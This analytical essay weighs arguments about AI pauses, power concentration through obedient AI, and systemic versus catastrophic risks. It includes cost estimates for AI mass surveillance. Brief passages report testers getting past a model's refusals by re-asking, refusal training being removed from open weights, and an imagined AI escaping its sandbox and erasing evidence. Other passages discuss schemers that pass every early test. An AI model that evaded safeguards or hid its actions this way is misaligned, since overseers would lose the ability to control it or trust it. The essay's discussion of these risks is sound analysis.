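Neither Belrose nor Barnett gives a probability that a pause would end in permanent tyranny. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also wrote for the debate, considered global totalitarianism "extremely unlikely" and thought a pause would add only slightly to the risk, since people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett disputed the word "extremely". Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or comply with them. David Manheim, who favored a moratorium,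 added that treaties often do some good without working perfectly, and that none has yet led to global tyranny.

These replies expose a tension in Belrose's position. The less likely governments are to agree on a worldwide pause, the less likely they are to create the authority that would enforce it. Belrose can consistently hold both objections, since one applies if a pause fails and the other if it succeeds. But anyone confident that a global pause is impossible can't also rank the resulting tyranny among the main risks of AI.

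Whether a campaign for a pause does more good than harm depends heavily on the risk of AI takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the campaign has a 30 percent chance of producing an indefinite pause, which has a 10 percent chance of leading to a world police state, which in turn has a 20 percent chance of never falling. The campaign then adds a 0.6 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Suppose it would also halve the risk of takeover. If that risk is 1 percent, as Belrose and Pope estimated for extinction, the campaign lowers it by half a percentage point and does slightly more harm than good, counting tyranny as equally bad. If the risk is 20 percent, the campaign lowers it by ten points, more than sixteen times the risk of tyranny it adds.

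A commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* described the same split. People who put the chance of doom at 10 percent had been natural allies of those who put it above 80 percent. But the commenter thought the regulation the second group wants had a significant chance of causing its own catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

The calculation leaves out tyranny that comes from AI itself. Pope worries about a dictator having obedient AI. Barnett concedes that there is a decent argument for preventing AI because it enables totalitarianism, though building a totalitarian state to prevent AI would defeat the purpose. If advanced AI makes dictatorships easier to run, an ordinary pause based on chip controls lowers the risk of tyranny while it lasts. Belrose and Barnett need to show that enforcing a pause is more dangerous than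 the technology, and neither essay does.

Barnett's later statements make it even harder to say that a pause ranks first. In one comment about which country should lead in AI, Barnett calls a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime "an important source of x-risk" (existential risk) and considers China more likely than the United States to create one. The comment doesn't discuss a pause.

By January 2026, Barnett had shifted his emphasis to the harm delay would do. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he calls the chance that AI directly causes human extinction very low and doubts that delay would reduce it much. He still counts coercion against restrictions but no longer warns of a police state. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a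 billion people whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved might die in that decade.

On those figures, a year of delay means up to 100 million more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, so a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1.25 points. This calculation ignores future generations, as Barnett intends. It also assumes that AI would save nearly everyone quickly, and the figure of a billion looks high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes. At that rate, the break-even point is 0.75 points, so someone who thinks a well-timed year of alignment research could lower the risk by a full point should want the pause, even by Barnett's method.

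In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), Barnett compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, because he expects most other progress to come to depend on AI. This is a reason to keep any pause short but has little to do with tyranny.

### Conditional pauses

Another contributor to the EA Forum debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, suggested pausing only when a model fails a safety test. Regulators would set a threshold in advance. For example, if a model could do 80 percent of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80 percent reliability, its developer would have to pause until it had good evidence that the danger wouldn't arise.

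The researcher weakly agreed with Belrose that an unconditional pause would be bad, but thought a conditional one would avoid much of the harm. Alignment researchers would have stronger models to study by the time it began. Clear signs of danger would also make more countries willing to join, and companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. The researcher agreed with Barnett that the evidence didn't justify a global police state, but thought that banning AI research and better hardware would be much easier than building such a state.

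This is the best answer to Belrose's essay, but Barnett's first premise still applies. A developer still has to produce evidence of safety before restarting. METR's review of Anthropic suggests how hard that can be, even for models that are probably low-risk. Unless regulators decide beforehand what evidence would be enough, a conditional pause could also become indefinite.

In 2026, people calling for a halt put more weight on agreements that each side could check. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* presents the case for "verifiable restraint" among the leading labs, along with the reply that defenses need hands-on experience. PulseAugur's *Scott Alexander explores arguments for and against a US-China AI pause agreement* summarizes an argument that China may have the stronger incentive to accept an enforceable pause. According to Dispatches, Trump plans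 to build data centers faster.

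## Pope: obedient AI in the hands of a few

Belrose and Barnett fear the kind of government that would be needed to stop AI. In an essay for the same 2023 debate, Pope worries about what ordinary governments and companies could do with AI that works exactly as they intend. He expects AI to give much more power to those who already have money and organization, and he wants lawmakers to prevent extreme cases of this.

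Pope starts from a claim he also uses against fears of takeover, that AI is easy to control. If so, AI probably won't rebel, but its owner has a workforce that will do anything it is told. Anyone convinced by his argument about takeover should therefore worry more about who owns the AI.

Pope doesn't put a probability on this danger. Oregon State University reported in 2024 that his "greatest trepidations" concerned AI's effect on social dynamics, which is the closest he comes to ranking this danger first.

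### Why Pope expects AI to concentrate power

People control each other mostly by changing what others see and hear, through offers, threats, arguments and lies. Lying to a person is risky because someone who catches a liar will remember it, but a developer can try a thousand lies on an AI without that risk. Pope and Belrose describe elsewhere other advantages that developers have over parents and teachers. People can also act on each other's brains directly, but only crudely, as in Pope's example of getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable. An employer can't put electrodes in workers' brains to make them more devoted, but developers routinely make equivalent changes to neural networks.

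Pope expects the gap to widen, because research on controlling AI is much easier than research on controlling people. Researchers can repeat experiments on a model exactly, they don't have to worry that it will sue them, and the results apply to every copy. He writes that a $50 million process for perfectly controlling one human wouldn't make economic sense, but the same process for an AI would be well worth the money.

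Jailbreaks are tricks people use to make a chatbot break its developer's rules. Pope argues that a jailbroken chatbot is still under control, but by the user instead of the developer. He compares citing jailbreaks as evidence against him to watching ping-pong and concluding that the balls have a natural tendency to turn around.

That answer works for an argument about power, and tests from 2026 support it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task. The testers got past this by asking again a few times. Anyone who has a model's weights can also often remove its refusal training, so refusals wouldn't stop a secret police force with its own copy for long.

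A commenter on Pope's essay objected that whatever makes an AI easy for people to control also makes it easy for the AI to control itself. An AI that broke out of its sandbox could edit its own code and erase the evidence, while a human prisoner can't perform brain surgery on himself. Pope replied that most humans don't live in a prison, so even an imperfect one makes AIs easier to control than people. He agreed that AIs will be better than people at controlling other AIs, and counted this as another force for centralization.

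The commenter's objection matters most for systems capable enough to escape, where Pope's case is weakest, as Marks showed. But an AI needs to be much less obedient to help someone concentrate power than to rule out a takeover. A model that sorts mail for a secret police only has to follow simple instructions most of the time, which models already do. Someone who rejects Pope's optimism about superhuman AI can still share his fear of a dictator with obedient AI.

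Pope's next premise is that the rich will own the best AI, because models improve as developers spend more on size, data and computing. He points out that OpenAI stopped being a pure nonprofit to raise that kind of money.

Pope's last premise is that societies have stayed as free as they have because of an "artificial" allocation of intelligence, in which everyone gets roughly one human brain, however rich they are. A billionaire or a president who wants more intelligence than that has to recruit people, who can quit, talk to a journalist or refuse an order. Pope writes that AI could let the powerful "directly convert money into extremely loyal intelligence".

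History only partly supports this. Human police and informers have kept many dictators in power for decades, so the need for human helpers is a weak safeguard. But it has mattered, because some regimes fell when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. To remove that safeguard, AI would have to replace the soldiers as well as the censors, which takes far more capable machines.

Pope concludes that beyond some level of centralization, "societies probably don't recover". He isn't sure how capable AI has to be to push them past that level, but thinks GPT-4 may be enough. He has also warned of a "values lock-in", in which social progress stops.

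The claim that such a tyranny would be permanent is the least supported step in Pope's argument. A government that reads everything could keep an opposition from organizing, but it would still have foreign enemies and rivals within its own elite. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany. For a tyranny to be permanent, it would probably have to rule the world or share it with similar regimes. Still, Pope's argument gives good reason to expect a regime with obedient AI to last much longer than earlier ones.

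### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Pope's main example is a government that has AI read its citizens' communications and decide whom to imprison. The AI could monitor most electronic messages and, because nearly everyone carries a smartphone, a large share of conversations. Pope thought GPT-4 could already recognize forbidden opinions, and that the hard part would be collecting and processing so much material.

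A rough estimate shows how little it now costs a government to have AI read what its citizens say and write. Suppose a country has 1.4 billion people, about as many as China, and each says or writes 15,000 words a day within reach of a phone. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and 15,000 English words come to about 20,000 tokens. The government's models would have to read 28 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 quadrillion a year. The table uses AISI's figures for the cost of a 100-million-token test run at the developers' advertised prices in July 2026.

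| Model | Cost of 100 million tokens | Yearly cost for the whole country | Yearly cost per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $120 million | $0.09 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $4.7 billion | $3.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $8.7 billion | $6.21 |

These figures are too low, because a model working through a long test rereads much of the same text, and developers charge far less for reread text than for new text. But even if new text cost 40 times as much with DeepSeek's model, the bill would be about $4.9 billion a year, or $3.50 per citizen. Collecting the messages and transcribing the speech would cost extra, but a large government could still afford it.

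The government could not do this with human censors. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour to read one citizen's messages from a single day. With eight-hour shifts and no days off, the government would need a censor for every eight citizens, or 175 million censors, and someone would have to read the censors' messages too. This is what Pope means when he says that present societies depend on limits to how far central control can grow.

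Mistakes are a bigger obstacle than money. If the model wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000 each day, it would produce 140,000 false alarms. The police would have to check them all or punish a lot of innocent people. A government that rules by fear might not mind punishing the innocent, but it would still need officers to make the arrests.

DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so a government could download them and run them on its own computers, and no company could then cut off its access.

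### AI surveillance and censorship in China

China's government already uses AI for parts of this. An interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes a police platform in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants. It gives individuals risk scores, which the police use to detain people for patterns of behavior rather than for specific crimes, evidently without requiring the platform to be accurate.

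Language models extend this from watching people to reading what they write. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. According to the Human Rights Foundation, the institute found that Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. The censorship supports Pope's first premise, since the developers evidently got their models to follow a political line.

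Evidence also comes from the companies whose tools people misuse. OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT for help planning a tool to monitor social media, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes more accounts, probably based in China, whose users wanted help designing such systems.

These users typically asked ChatGPT for designs or advertising rather than having it do the monitoring, so the cases are better evidence of demand than of working systems. OpenAI also can't see what governments do with models they run themselves.

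Of Pope's predictions, this one has held up best, although existing systems fall short of the system Pope imagined. The Xinjiang platform still relies partly on human informants, and a tool that scans social media posts does far less than one that reads everyone's private messages. But the components exist, somebody is paying for them, and automated reading is now cheap.

The Strategist article *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* makes a complaint similar to Pope's. It argues that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out protection from governments, and that democracies should take China as a warning.

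### Who has the models and who has the chips

Pope's premise about rich developers has also held up, at least for the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 on their own, and universities made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips.

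The strongest evidence against Pope comes from open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long after a closed model each open model reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

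Most other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months for early 2026. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are secret. Perhaps some developers of open models tune them to the public tests.

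Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. Open models have also become useful for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for anything of economic value, but that newer open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. So a company can't expect to keep a given level of AI to itself for long.

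A few months might still be enough if AI progress became very fast. The lag may also be longer than it looks, because Raschka could compare only public models and the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Open weights also give people access to equally good AI without giving them the computers to run equal amounts of it. Anyone can download Kimi, but someone with one computer can run only a few copies, while the owner of a giant data center can run enormous numbers. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center cost about $35 billion and has as much computing power as 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This inequality matters to Pope's argument because he fears that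 people with enough money could buy large amounts of loyal AI.

The owners rent out much of this computing power, so 71 percent overstates their control. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic using 15 to 20 percent. But these two are growing faster than the rest. In Epoch AI's deliberately simple example, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, so they would use about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI also warns that growth may slow before then, because sustaining it would soon require enormous investment.

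The blog post *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts this trend with the 1970s, when computers were becoming smaller and more widely distributed. Its author worries that the few who can afford the biggest systems will capture all the wealth those systems produce, and that concentration of power could be the "default path".

But Pope expects cheap access to AI to be one of the main limits on centralization, an argument he takes from the economics writer Noah Smith. Running an AI costs far less than training it, so once a model has learned a skill, giving that skill to more people is cheap. The rich then gain less from being able to hire scarce experts.

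Prices since then support Smith. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Its *Open-weight models* also lists the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the best AI from a year or less earlier.

But falling prices also help the secret police. Even at the slowest of those rates, the $4.9 billion surveillance bill would drop to about $540 million after a year. Cheap open models weaken any company's monopoly on AI, but they also make a surveillance state easier to run. Pope treats both dangers as centralization, but a policy that reduces one can make the other worse.

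### Rules that spread power and rules that concentrate it

Pope does not assume that regulation always centralizes power. He thinks a pause that covered all the leading labs equally would very likely spread power, because others could catch up. If the pause covered only half of them, the other half would pull further ahead. He tentatively guesses that slower hardware progress would also spread power, since large organizations would gain less from their chips.

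This view differs somewhat from Belrose's, but both could be right, because Belrose is concerned with the authority that enforces a worldwide pause and Pope with the competition between labs. Raschka's figures suggest that competitors could catch up quickly. If the closed labs had stopped on December 3 and the makers of Kimi had continued at the same pace, they would have caught up in about three months. It would take longer if they depend on copying the closed models.

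Pope even suspects that AI regulation will reduce centralization on average, because countries that are behind in AI have less reason to be strict and polls found their people more enthusiastic about it. He makes an exception for China, which was enthusiastic, authoritarian and already strong in AI. That exception matters now because strict American rules would shift power mainly to China. Stanford HAI counts 30 notable models from China in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and two from Europe.

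The rule Pope fears most is a general approval process. Anyone who wanted to adapt an AI to a new purpose would have to persuade a government panel, which could refuse because it found the purpose inappropriate or worried about jobs. Whoever controlled the panel could veto any use they disliked, so politicians would fight to control it. The panel would also have a strong interest in alignment never being considered solved. Pope compares this to letting the government decide which computers could connect to each other in the early internet's ARPANET era, when that might have seemed a minor power.

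If there must be a panel, Pope would limit it to specific safety concerns that are narrowly defined and measured as objectively as possible. These limits would make the panel less useful to politicians, although someone would still have to choose the measurements.

Pope also warns against rules that create lasting inequality in who can use the best AI. A ban on open-weight models could do this. Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that restricting powerful models could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. Pope is more careful, because he judges each rule by its effect.

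Pope's own proposals are mostly limits on governments. He would forbid them to use AI for mass censorship or control, and would oppose such uses abroad. He wants oversight and a right of appeal to keep AI rules from serving political ends. He also wants an office that advises on how policies can support personal autonomy. He proposes a "right to refuse simulation" because someone could train an AI to imitate how a particular person learns, then use it to find experiences that would change that person's beliefs. He would also prevent any large and lasting gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the wealthy, politicians and security services.

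Pope limits the ban on censorship to countries willing to pass one, so it would do little where it is needed most. It could still help in a democracy, especially if legislators act before an agency has built the system and come to depend on it. The proposal about gaps is harder to carry out. A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public but lets selected partners use it creates the gap Pope wants to prevent. He doesn't say how long a gap may last.

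### How much concentration defense requires

Belrose's hope that centralized power will help defense win seems to conflict with Pope's concern, but Pope's replies to commenters narrow the disagreement. When one commenter asked whether he would go as far as fully open AI, which terrorists and dictators could also use, Pope said he wasn't arguing for that. He thinks the world is now near the decentralized end of what AI makes possible, and he is warning against a large shift toward the centralized end.

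He could therefore accept whatever concentration is needed to stop terrorists, as long as society could still recover from it. Neither he nor Belrose has estimated how much concentration is needed or how much a society can recover from. If stopping terrorists requires more concentration than a free society can survive, it will be impossible to both stop them and preserve a free society.

Pope's argument about defense may not require much concentration of power, because many owners could share the computing power behind well-behaved AI. Five competing companies could together outspend any terrorist, and none could easily rule alone. LeCun would still worry about so few companies, but they are safer than a single owner as long as no government can command them all. However, the five that own most of the world's AI computing power are all subject to American law.

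## Narayanan and Kapoor: inequality and democratic decline above catastrophe

Pope fears what a few owners could do with obedient AI. Narayanan and Kapoor share that fear, but they also worry about harms that could arise without anyone plotting to seize power. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute considers accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They accept that the first four could be catastrophic. But if AI is normal technology, they write, the systemic risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones".

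Narayanan and Kapoor name eleven systemic risks. AI could entrench bias and discrimination, wipe out many jobs in particular occupations, worsen working conditions and increase inequality. It could concentrate power, erode social trust, pollute the supply of information and weaken the free press. It could also contribute to democratic backsliding, make mass surveillance easier and help authoritarian governments. They don't rank these risks against each other, but inequality is the example they give when they first mention the downsides of normal AI. Later they write that people will most commonly do harm with AI through business practices that "magnify inequalities".

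They put these harms first because they expect people and organizations to use AI for their own ends and so amplify problems society already has. An employer can use AI to push down wages even when the AI works properly. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, when people crowded into cities to do harsh, badly paid work, and socialism and Marxism grew up in response.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already distinguished a sudden AI takeover from a slow accumulation of damage that ends in existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say their focus shifts roughly from the sudden kind to the slow kind. But Kasirzadeh's slow catastrophe still depends largely on attackers such as hackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about "the current path of capitalism" and doubt that it would end in an existential catastrophe.

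If systemic harms are less severe than catastrophe, they can rank first by expected loss only if they are much more likely. In the invented figures used earlier, rising inequality had an expected loss of 3.5, and a takeover would cause a loss of 1,000. For inequality to matter ten times as much as takeover, the chance of takeover would have to be 0.035 percent. If all eleven systemic harms were counted together and each had the same expected loss as inequality, that chance could be about 0.4 percent. Even Belrose and Pope's estimate of 1 percent would be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation, but anyone who accepts it needs to think catastrophe very unlikely to agree with them.

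### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor rank accidents low because accidents cost companies money, so they expect developers and the businesses that deploy AI to prevent most of them. They want safety regulation to fill the gaps. The exception is if a single company's AI agent controlled almost every phone and laptop. Its failure could destroy everyone's data, and the company's later bankruptcy would not make up for the loss. They see this mainly as a problem of concentrated power.

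In an AI arms race, competitors deploy ever more powerful systems without enough oversight, and careful companies lose out to reckless ones. American steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and garment factories had similar races. They could neglect safety because the harm fell on workers and customers, who had trouble judging the danger beforehand. The races ended when regulation made the companies pay for that harm.

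Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause success in this industry, where regulators could revoke licenses. They discuss only four companies, though, and they left open what would happen to the fourth, Tesla, which had also been aggressive.

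Social media turned out worse. TikTok pushed its rivals to fill their feeds with recommendations, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the harm. Investigators can usually work out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but it is much harder to establish that a feed made someone miserable, and researchers still disagree about how much damage feeds do. Society has also had a century to develop safety standards for cars, whose first manufacturers didn't consider safety their job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

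This comparison supports their ranking better than the claim that systemic harms matter "far more". Most of the systemic risks resemble the harms of social media. Nobody can trace the closure of a local newspaper to one company's model, so no company pays for it and regulators have no obvious culprit. Someone who ranks dangers by how badly ordinary institutions cope with them could reasonably put systemic risks first, even if a catastrophe would be far worse.

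Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race to deploy unsafe AI, because the accidents would mostly hurt their own people. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. The comparison works only because they explicitly exclude military AI. In the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, the AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

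The AI Futures Project thinks the exclusion undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument about arms races. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which came out a few months later, points out that the American military gets its most advanced AI from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google. A government worried about a military rival may therefore hesitate to restrain those companies. That seems right for the companies that build the leading models, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still works for hospitals, airlines and car makers, whose regulators have no such reason to hold back.

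### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" in an unusual sense, to describe uncertainty that more evidence could resolve. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, so the real odds were 0 or 100 percent. The 2 percent reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

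Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by this definition. Nuclear war is not, because if an analyst put its risk in the next decade at 10 percent, that number would mostly reflect events that haven't happened yet, and further observation would be unlikely to remove much of the uncertainty. A speculative risk doesn't have to be small, so YR4 would have been just as speculative if astronomers had given it a 50 percent chance of impact.

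They illustrate the definition with a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes all the world's resources, including those people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that followed its goal this literally would never gain that much control. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work.

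The AI Futures Project offers a counterexample from July 2025, when the social network X released an update of its chatbot Grok. The chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took it down, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but soon restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The shutdown was too brief to suggest that carelessly released systems quickly lose their place in the market.

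A schemer is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it would pass every early test. They call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and expect AI to help detect it. That is reasonable for models weaker than their overseers, but they leave open whether it holds for superhuman systems, a question Marks and Greenblatt raised in response to Belrose and Pope.

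Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to rank risks by probability because they see no sound way to estimate the probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no exact model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. The harms and benefits of policies are just as uncertain. Limiting access to AI might even make a catastrophe more likely, and the benefit of preventing extinction depends on whether one counts the people who would otherwise have lived.

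They also object on political grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they think governments should choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions about AI turn out to be wrong.

### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

The AI Futures Project argues against separating speculative risks from other risks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Elsewhere, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with perfect knowledge of the future would put nuclear war and AI catastrophe each at either 0 or 100 percent. Hidden facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AIs will act like agents, could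 also settle either question. The group concedes that AI is harder to forecast but sees this as a difference of degree.

*AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues nearly the opposite. Its author accepts the distinction but groups AI with nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI.

Both objections have some force because an AI catastrophe involves both kinds of uncertainty. Research may be able to establish whether today's training methods produce schemers once models become superhuman, just as it can establish the path of an asteroid. Whether companies would then stop using those methods is more like whether countries will start a nuclear war.

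The AI Futures Project thinks that even if the category of speculative risks made sense, putting those risks last would be a mistake. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes are rare and that the forecast needed too many unproven assumptions. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the base-raters. It accuses them of treating great uncertainty as a guarantee of safety.

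The group adds that the systemic risks would fail the same test, because nobody has a precise model of how AI affects social trust, and AI might even improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give this objection some support in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict. AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not materialize. In December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation isn't an AI problem. By their own account, one of the more obvious routes from AI to democratic decline was weaker than many people had feared.

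In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the AI Futures Project's reply, which they attribute to Scott Alexander, "mostly talks past us". They decline to answer it point by point and don't defend the category of speculative risk. They do respond on self-improving AI, the limits of human forecasting and the speed of adoption.

The AI Futures Project has the better argument about the ranking, as the asteroid YR4 helps to show. The chance that the risk from YR4 was zero gave astronomers a reason to keep measuring. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks and build early warning systems. They also expect stronger defenses against criminals to help against misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The two sides' priorities conflict on some policies, such as open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor would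 cautiously encourage even though this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adapt because adoption is slow. They looked at about 50 ways organizations use algorithms to predict individuals' behavior, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one until they also rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

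The AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The *AI 2027* scenario requires only that AI companies, the government and the military adopt AI quickly.

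Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT's "thinking" models take longer to answer but do better on hard questions. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, so the 12 percent doesn't contradict the 76 percent.

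All of these figures are at least a year old. In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) offered newer evidence about what holds people back. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to give work to an AI. One agent with 70 percent accuracy might do the same 70 percent of tasks correctly every time, and a business could safely give it those tasks. Another might fail at random 30 percent of the time on any task, so it would get a daily task right five days in a row only 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). Narayanan found that the usual tests of agents give both the same score.

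In November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, an article in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, argued that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That may well be true of the public, but it doesn't answer the point about AI companies. The LessWrong post reports that Anthropic's coding agent wrote about 90 percent of its own code, which is very fast adoption at one of the few places where the *AI 2027* scenario depends on it.

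Each side has therefore picked roughly the right measure for the danger it ranks first. The fastest adopters matter most for a takeover, which could begin in a single laboratory, while inequality across an economy depends on what ordinary employers do. But slow adoption also weakens the case for ranking inequality first, because it delays the systemic harms along with the benefits. AI can't do much to wages across an economy while most people use it for a small part of their work. Misuse may not be delayed, because an attacker can do damage without reorganizing a company first, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

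### Jobs in 2026

The evidence on employment mostly favors Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the speed of change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), they report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, though not about safety. American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages rose even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

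In the keynote, Narayanan mentions that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years earlier that AI would leave almost no radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists has since grown. AI came close to matching human translators nearly a decade ago, yet translator employment has stayed about the same. Narayanan attributes this to people wanting more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper.

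He adds that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI made the coding ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole job would take 70 percent as long, making an engineer about 1.4 times as productive. That could still eliminate jobs if demand for software stayed the same, but demand has grown enormously with every earlier improvement in programming tools.

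Averages can hide the kind of harm Narayanan and Kapoor fear. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement in the United States, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

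If the Stanford gap comes from AI, it fits the list of systemic risks better than it fits a forecast of mass unemployment, because the loss falls on a particular group while the economy as a whole looks healthy. As with social media, researchers can argue for years about how much of the gap AI caused, while no company has to answer for it.

### When the ranking stops applying

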